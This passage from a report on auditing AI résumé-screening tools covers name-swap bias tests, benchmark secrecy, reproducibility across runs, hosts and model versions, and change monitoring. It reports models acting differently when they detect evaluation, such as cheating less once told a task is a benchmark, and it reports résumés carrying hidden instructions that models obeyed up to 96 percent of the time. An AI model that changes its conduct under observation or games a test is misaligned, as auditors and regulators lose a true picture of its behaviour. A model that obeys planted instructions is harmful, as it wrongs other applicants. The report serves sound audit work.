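The 70 percent for camouflaged sets is mostly a result of how the question was asked, so it contradicts this less than it seems to. The models chose "fairness test" slightly more often for the placebo in the fourth row, which has no difference between groups to test, so offering that option apparently suggested the answer. The unprompted figures may be too low, because a model may not mention something it could recognise. The researchers also counted those answers with a keyword rule that nobody has checked independently. They treat the unprompted figures as lower limits and the prompted ones as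 upper limits.

Recognizing the test does not prove that a model changed its decision. The models tied the obvious matched sets, but they also tied the sets that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that they were hiding a preference. Because the answers did not vary, the researchers could not test whether recognition affected them. They also asked about the test's purpose only after the model had decided, so its reply does not establish that it had identified the test when it made the decision.

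Most swap tests show the model one matched candidate at a time. Morla and colleagues sent each application as a separate request, as did Gao and colleagues, so no request revealed that the same profile was also sent under another name. This removes the most obvious clue that the model is being tested, though a 60-word profile with no employer names may still look artificial.

### Does noticing a test change the result?

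The general evidence that models notice tests is strong. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96 percent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That test examined whether the model behaves as its developer intends, not how it makes hiring decisions.

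Evidence about the effect on behaviour is more mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses Anthropic's own audit of the same model. In 43 percent of the transcripts, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of the effect.

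Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), directly measured how telling a model that a task is part of a benchmark affects cheating. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same line had almost no effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

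In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Unexpectedly, all six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured shifted its results substantially. A false description shifted them in the opposite direction from a true one.

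If hiring decisions work the same way, the danger is that the input reveals what the test measures, as four copies of one résumé under the names Emily, Lakisha, Mei and Guadalupe do, rather than that the model suspects a test. A model might then treat the candidates more equally than it would in practice, or overcompensate in favour of minority names. Lukk's models also had larger funding gaps between groups when the appeals differed than when they were identical, which fits this explanation, though noise may account for part of the difference.

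An auditor can test for this effect by running camouflaged applications twice, once unchanged and once with a sentence stating that the purpose is to check for racial bias. If the callback gap shrinks in the second run, the model's answers depend on cues about the test's purpose, and the auditor should distrust results from matched sets that are obviously tests.

Camouflage makes a test less precise. Each request contains applications of different quality, so the auditor can compare groups only across many requests. This is partly why Vohra and Ravikiran had to add 12,000 ranked applications in hiring. Camouflage hides the test only from the model. A vendor who examined the auditor's requests together would soon see the same profiles under different names.

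### Secret profiles and published fingerprints

Morla and colleagues divide AgentFairBench into a public set of profiles and a secret one. Anyone can run the public set and submit the results. If the benchmark's maintainers have access to the model, they run the secret set themselves and publish a verified score. Otherwise they only recalculate the score from the submitter's saved answers, or publish it as self-reported. The leaderboard displays the three kinds of score differently, so that readers don't mistake a recalculation for an independent test.

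If a test is secret, outsiders have to trust the people who keep it. To reduce this problem, the maintainers publish the size and make-up of the secret set, the rules for building it, and a hash of each profile and of the whole file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text that does not disclose the text itself. Anyone who later sees the file can use the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered it, so the maintainers cannot secretly replace profiles to help or hurt a particular model.

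The fingerprints cannot show whether the profiles are good, so the researchers asked one practitioner in each field to rate every profile's difficulty. The practitioners agreed with 40 of the 48 original labels.

The researchers also put a rare string of characters, called a canary, on every secret profile. If a model reproduces the string and its developer was never given access to the secret profiles, those profiles have probably leaked. The public profiles do not contain the canary, so the researchers can use them to measure how often the check gives a false alarm. The check would not detect leaked profiles if a developer removed the string before training, and it would not detect training on similar profiles.

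Morla and colleagues acknowledge that the secret set "protects against contamination, not against every form of gaming". None of the results in their paper, including their own, has the verified status. To test a closed model, the maintainers also have to send the secret profiles to the developer's servers, and a developer that kept the requests could have the whole set after a single run.

Auditors should replace the profiles regularly and publish the old ones so that outsiders can check past results. New profiles are easy to write with a language model, but names are harder to replace because researchers have to test how people perceive each one. Even if the profiles stay secret, a vendor can still train its system to ignore names, or it can recognise the auditor's account.

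### Testing without an announcement

Auditors can best guard against a substitute system by applying for jobs as ordinary applicants would. The employer then has no reason to treat their applications differently, and the results reflect the real prompt and cut-off, as well as the decisions of any recruiter who reviews the ranking.

This is hard to do at the necessary scale because the tester has to vary the résumés, as in the field experiments, and so loses the precision of matched pairs. Detecting a gap between contact rates of 25 and 23 percent, close to what Kline and colleagues found, takes about 7,100 applications per group. They sent at most eight applications per vacancy, and at that rate a tester would need nearly 1,800 vacancies at the same employer. With 500 applications per group, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more. Fake applications also take up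 recruiters' time and may breach a website's terms of use, and identity checks could block them.

A tester could instead subscribe to the vendor's product as an ordinary customer, which European authorities are allowed to do under a cover identity, and run thousands of matched pairs. This tests the product customers receive, but not the settings another employer uses. A vendor might also notice a new customer with an unusual number of similar applicants.

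Combining the methods makes more sense. An auditor can use an announced swap test to measure a small gap precisely, and a few hundred real or covert applications to check whether the system tested was the one deployed.

Realistic material also makes a test harder for the model to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes tests built from past conversations with real users, with identifying details removed. The tests use real conversations partly because models behave differently when they infer that they are being evaluated. An employer could similarly rerun last month's applications with only the names changed. Outside auditors would need the employer's cooperation to do this. OpenAI acknowledges the same obstacle for its own models, since outside evaluators generally cannot get private user data.

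An auditor can also compare the test result with the selection rates of real applicants. A gap that appears only among real applicants does not prove that the vendor gamed the test, since qualifications or neutral criteria can also cause one. But selection rates are harder to game than a swap test because, unless the employer falsifies its records, it can improve the rates only by changing which applicants advance.

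## Can an outsider repeat the test on a closed model?

Even when the vendor is honest, an outsider who repeats a swap test may get a different result. An outsider who can only query a closed model can usually check an average, such as a callback gap, but seldom the individual answers behind it. Without help from the vendor or the employer, the outsider is testing the public model rather than the hiring tool.

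### Three things "repeating" can mean

A tester repeats the computation if each input gets the same answer as before. A tester reproduces the estimate if the new callback gap agrees with the published one within the error of the two tests. Two testers reach the same verdict if their gaps fall on the same side of a limit, such as 1 percentage point.

A repeated test can give nearly the same overall estimate even when individual results change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used GPT-5 to write software tests for the same 43 requirements three times. The overall success rate was close to 96 percent each time, but the number of valid tests changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

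Two testers can also get similar estimates but reach different verdicts, even if neither makes a mistake. With 5,000 matched pairs, of which 5.8 percent flip, the typical error in the measured gap is 0.34 percentage points. Suppose a tool passes if its measured gap is under 1 point. If the true gap is 0.2 points, two testers will disagree about 2 percent of the time. If it is 0.9 points, they will disagree 47 percent of the time.

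A regulator mainly needs the verdict to be repeatable, because it cannot fairly enforce a limit that a firm meets or breaks depending on who runs the test. It can get a repeatable verdict without identical answers by requiring a result well inside the limit. A court considering one rejected applicant needs something closer to a repeat of the original computation, because the dispute is about what the tool did with her application.

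### Variation between identical runs

Most variation between runs comes from sampling, the random choice of words. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it, so Gao and colleagues are not quite right to describe their decisions at that setting as deterministic. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

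Those figures count any change in wording, so they overstate the problem for a yes-or-no question. Bellibatlu and colleagues' figure of 2.3 percent, for such decisions at temperature zero, is a better guide.

The remaining changes occur mostly in close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared runs on several kinds of chip and with different batch sizes. Numerical noise hardly affected words whose probability was near 0 or 1, but it mattered for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A swap test needs borderline candidates to detect bias, and the model's answers about them are the hardest to repeat.

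The callback gap is much steadier than individual answers. If identical runs disagree on 2.3 percent of decisions, rerunning the same 5,000 pairs will typically shift the gap by about 0.3 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured 8.7 percent disagreement for Claude Haiku, which gives a typical shift of 0.6 points. A shift of more than twice these amounts suggests a cause other than chance.

### Settings that the provider ignores or refuses

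A tester cannot always choose the temperature. GPT-5 does not let users set it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model hosts, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting without returning an error, so a tester who has not read the guide will report a temperature of zero in good faith. Vohra and Ravikiran list a temperature of zero for all five of their models, including Sonnet 5, but acknowledge that two of the services added sampling they could not control.

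An outsider may also be unable to control a model's reasoning settings. Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning off where they could, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's service did not allow this, and the model used an average of 327 tokens (word fragments) of hidden reasoning per request. Excluding Gemini raised the models' average rating advantage for Black names in hiring only from 0.04 to 0.05 standard deviations.

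The services also change which settings they accept. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one way of setting how hard Claude 4.6 and newer models should reason, but it then began passing the setting on. An audit script that used it would have sent the same request before and after that date and received answers from a differently configured model. A rejected request is easier to notice. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model returns an error if a request forces it to use a tool. Some testers force tool use to make a model submit its decision in a fixed form. They would have to rewrite the test, and the new wording might affect the result.

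### One model on different hosts

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, and many firms then sell access to the same model. Gao and colleagues reached their fourteen models through three such firms. A firm that hosts a model chooses the software and chips, and may compress the model to save money. *compar:IA* (2026), about the French government's site for comparing chatbots, notes that some hosts may serve compressed versions without saying so.

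The same model's accuracy can differ widely between hosts on hard tasks. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B the same small set of maths problems at 11 hosts, and its accuracy ranged from 40 to 75 percent. On an easy classification task, every host they tested scored 100 percent. Price did not predict accuracy.

The software alone accounts for part of this. In an extreme case cited in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Pape and colleagues found that one model's score on maths problems varied by 16.6 points across five software packages, with identical weights, prompts and hardware. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) reports that changing the software typically moved benchmark scores by about 2.7 points, or 4.4 points when the researchers also allowed random sampling and left each package on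 its default settings.

None of these studies measured a callback gap. Pairing should cancel much of the host's effect, because a host that makes the model stricter does so for both names. But if an intermediary sends the two members of a pair to different hosts, the difference between hosts adds flips that the name didn't cause. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by keeping each model on a single host.

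Individual decisions are more likely than overall rates to change between hosts. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that two software packages often differed on many more questions than their accuracy scores suggested, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. An applicant could therefore be rejected on one host and accepted on another, even if the callback rate is the same on both.

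### Silent updates and retired versions

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model interfaces from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per interface per year. They found none at OpenAI's 19 interfaces, and 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. Two providers replied that they could not share details and two did not answer, so outsiders do not know what most of the changes were.

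A closed model's behaviour can change because of a fault. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice to customers, reported that a bug had degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers between 5 August and 4 September 2025, and that a second bug had affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 in late August would have been using a partly faulty service, even though the model name they recorded was correct.

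When a developer retires a model version, outsiders can no longer rerun the test on it. They can only check the answers that somebody saved.

### What this means for a yearly audit

Gao and colleagues tested three successive OpenAI models with the same prompt and candidates, and their results show how quickly an audit can go out of date. Positive gaps favour White names and negative ones favour Black names.

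| Model | Released | Callback gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points |

These are three separate products, so a hiring tool would change in this way only if its vendor replaced the model. Suppose an employer audited a tool built on GPT-3.5 in January 2024 and the vendor switched to GPT-4o mini in July. The audit would remain current for another six months, showing a preference for White names although the tool now slightly favoured Black ones.

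The difference between the first two models is 2.73 points. If 5.8 percent of pairs flip, two audits of about 1,200 pairs each would have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting the 0.47-point difference between the second and third models with the same probability would take about 41,000 pairs per audit. Gao and colleagues describe GPT-4o mini as significantly favouring Black names and GPT-5.4 mini as neutral, but this does not show that the gap shrank. If the two estimates are about equally precise, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time even if the gap had not changed. An auditor who wants to know whether a tool has changed should test the difference between the two audits rather than compare their verdicts.

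New York City requires a new audit after a year, and the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Both triggers are useful. A new model version should prompt a retest because the gap can reverse between versions, and so should a new prompt, host, cut-off or reasoning setting. Employers still need a fixed retest date because any of these can change without their knowledge.

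Retesting this often is affordable if the tester can query the system freely. At $3 per million tokens, the price Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, testing 5,000 pairs of 1,000-token applications would cost about $30. Morla and colleagues put the cost of their whole benchmark at less than $10 per model.

### Older hiring tools could be rerun

The pymetrics classifiers that scored applicants' gameplay did not have most of these problems. Each was a fixed model that turned stored gameplay data into a score, with no sampling and no prompt. Bommasani and colleagues relied on this for the simulation in which the company scored past applicants with 495 models.

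Outsiders depended on pymetrics to run the models, and the company could produce results for only 939 of the 1,000 people sampled because its infrastructure had changed over the years. The researchers' agreement restricted what they could disclose, and their access ended on 31 December 2025. Anyone who wants to check the figures now needs a new agreement.

### Who holds which piece

No single firm can rerun an old decision made with a tool built on a closed language model. The developer has the weights and decides how long to keep a version available. The vendor has the system prompt and the software that turns the model's answer into a score. The employer has the job criteria, the cut-off and the applicants' records. There may also be a host between the developer and the vendor, with its own software and settings.

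The vendor's configuration can change a model's behaviour drastically. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés, some of which contained hidden instructions to favour the candidate. With a basic prompt, the models followed these instructions up to about 96 percent of the time. When the researchers clearly separated the résumé from the instructions and specified who could change the rules, the rate fell below 6 percent. They conclude that fitness for use is a property of the whole configured system, not of the model. Their own name swaps, which included Indian surnames associated with caste, showed little or no bias, but by their argument that result applies only to the configurations they tested.

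| Access | What the tester can run | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface to the model | Invented candidates under the tester's own prompts | How that model responds to names under those prompts, on those dates |
| Customer account with the vendor | The same candidates through the vendor's product | How the product behaves with the tester's settings |
| Copy of the employer's configuration | The same candidates with the real prompt, criteria and cut-off | The tool's callback gap, if the copy is accurate |
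| Supervised access to the tool and its records | All of the above, plus past applications | Whether the copy matches past decisions, and selection rates among real applicants |

Someone with only the public interface cannot determine the callback gap of an employer's tool. If the public model penalises a group under many different prompts, that is a good reason to ask the employer for a test of its own configuration. Finding no penalty is weaker evidence, since the employer's prompt may differ. *compar:IA* also points out that users of a closed interface cannot tell whether an answer comes from the model alone or from extra processing around it.

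An outsider can learn more from the public interface when the employer has added little to the model. Castleman and colleagues say that many organisations screen résumés with general-purpose models they have not adapted. If a recruiter sends résumés to such a model with a short instruction, an outsider who knows the instruction and the model version can come close to reproducing the real process.

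### Fixed versions, saved answers and repeated runs

The simplest remedy is to use a fixed model version and record its full name, the host, the settings and the dates. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change at OpenAI, which suggests that a fixed version can be stable for months, but Anthropic's bugs show that the name alone doesn't guarantee this. With open weights, a tester can also store the model. Morla and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own computer and published a digital fingerprint of its weights, and it is the only one of their four models whose answers outsiders can reproduce exactly. A tester also has to record the software that runs the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that only about 36 percent of papers that ran models locally and released no code named this software.

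Outsiders can check the analysis using saved prompts and raw answers. Anyone can recalculate every figure in Morla and colleagues' paper from their saved decisions without querying a model. Recalculating would expose an arithmetic error or a flattering choice of statistic, but not a fabricated answer or a bad batch of runs that the tester left out. The saved records also preserve evidence about a model after its developer retires it.

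Repeated runs show how much an estimate varies. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their equivalence bounds leave out variation between runs, so the bounds are somewhat too narrow. A tester can run the whole test on three different days and report all three gaps. If the gaps differ by more than expected from identical runs, the model or its host probably changed during the test.

### Checking that the model is still the same

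Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring method is a cheap way to detect changes in between. It sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the likeliest replies, which are a measure of how strongly the model favoured each. The method averages these over several requests made at one time and several made later, then takes the average distance between the two sets:

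S = average over all replies of |earlier mean log probability − later mean log probability|

To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the requests between the two periods and recalculate S each time. If the real S exceeds nearly all the shuffled values, something has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods.

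Only 23 percent of the interfaces the researchers reached through OpenRouter return log probabilities. For the rest, a tester can compare the model's answers instead. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) does this with a fixed set of prompts, and describes another method that uses prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers. A swap test's prompts about borderline candidates are of this kind, so an auditor could save a few hundred of them, rerun them each month and count how many decisions changed.

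These tests can detect a change but can't identify its cause. An update to the chips could trigger the same alarm as a new model, and neither necessarily affects how the tool treats names, so an alarm is a reason to rerun the swap test. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them from the old version.

### Fewer queries

Some products charge for each candidate or limit the number of requests, which makes a large audit expensive or difficult. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing each query based on the answers received so far. Its software trains small models to imitate those answers, finds the imitations with the largest and smallest gaps between groups, and queries the real system on the cases where those two disagree most. Each new answer rules out some imitations, which narrows the range of possible gaps.

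Morla and colleagues cite this work as needing up to 40 times fewer queries than ordinary sampling. The figure is real but comes from the most favourable case, in which the researchers had planted a severe bias in a hate speech detector.

| System tested | Allowed error | Queries with ordinary sampling | Queries with the new method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, planted bias | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 | 41 times |
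| Hate speech, planted bias | 0.05 | 452 | 80 | 5.7 times |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 | 5.1 times |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations | 0.05 | 212 | 148 | 1.4 times |

For a commercial model, the method therefore gives a saving of about five times at best. It also compares how accurately a system ranks members of two groups, rather than measuring a callback gap, so the auditor needs the correct answer for every case, and nobody has that for job applicants. An auditor could borrow the idea by using most queries on borderline candidates, but would then have to weight the results to match the full range of applicants.

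### Access to the real system

Cheaper queries do not help an outsider who cannot access the employer's configuration, and companies rarely grant that access voluntarily. In the Workday case, the court has also refused to order the company to disclose its customers' applicant data. The pymetrics study used a workable arrangement in which the vendor runs the system on cases the researchers choose, under a contract that protects both its trade secrets and their independence. An auditor could run a swap test the same way, by supplying matched pairs and receiving every raw answer. The auditor would still have to check that the vendor had used the deployed tool, for instance by replaying past applications.

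A vendor can keep the prompt, software and settings needed to repeat a swap test, and an employer can keep its criteria and records, but neither can keep the model if it is closed. To rerun a disputed decision years later, an authority therefore needs the developer to keep the old version, which the EU's AI Office can order for the systems it supervises.
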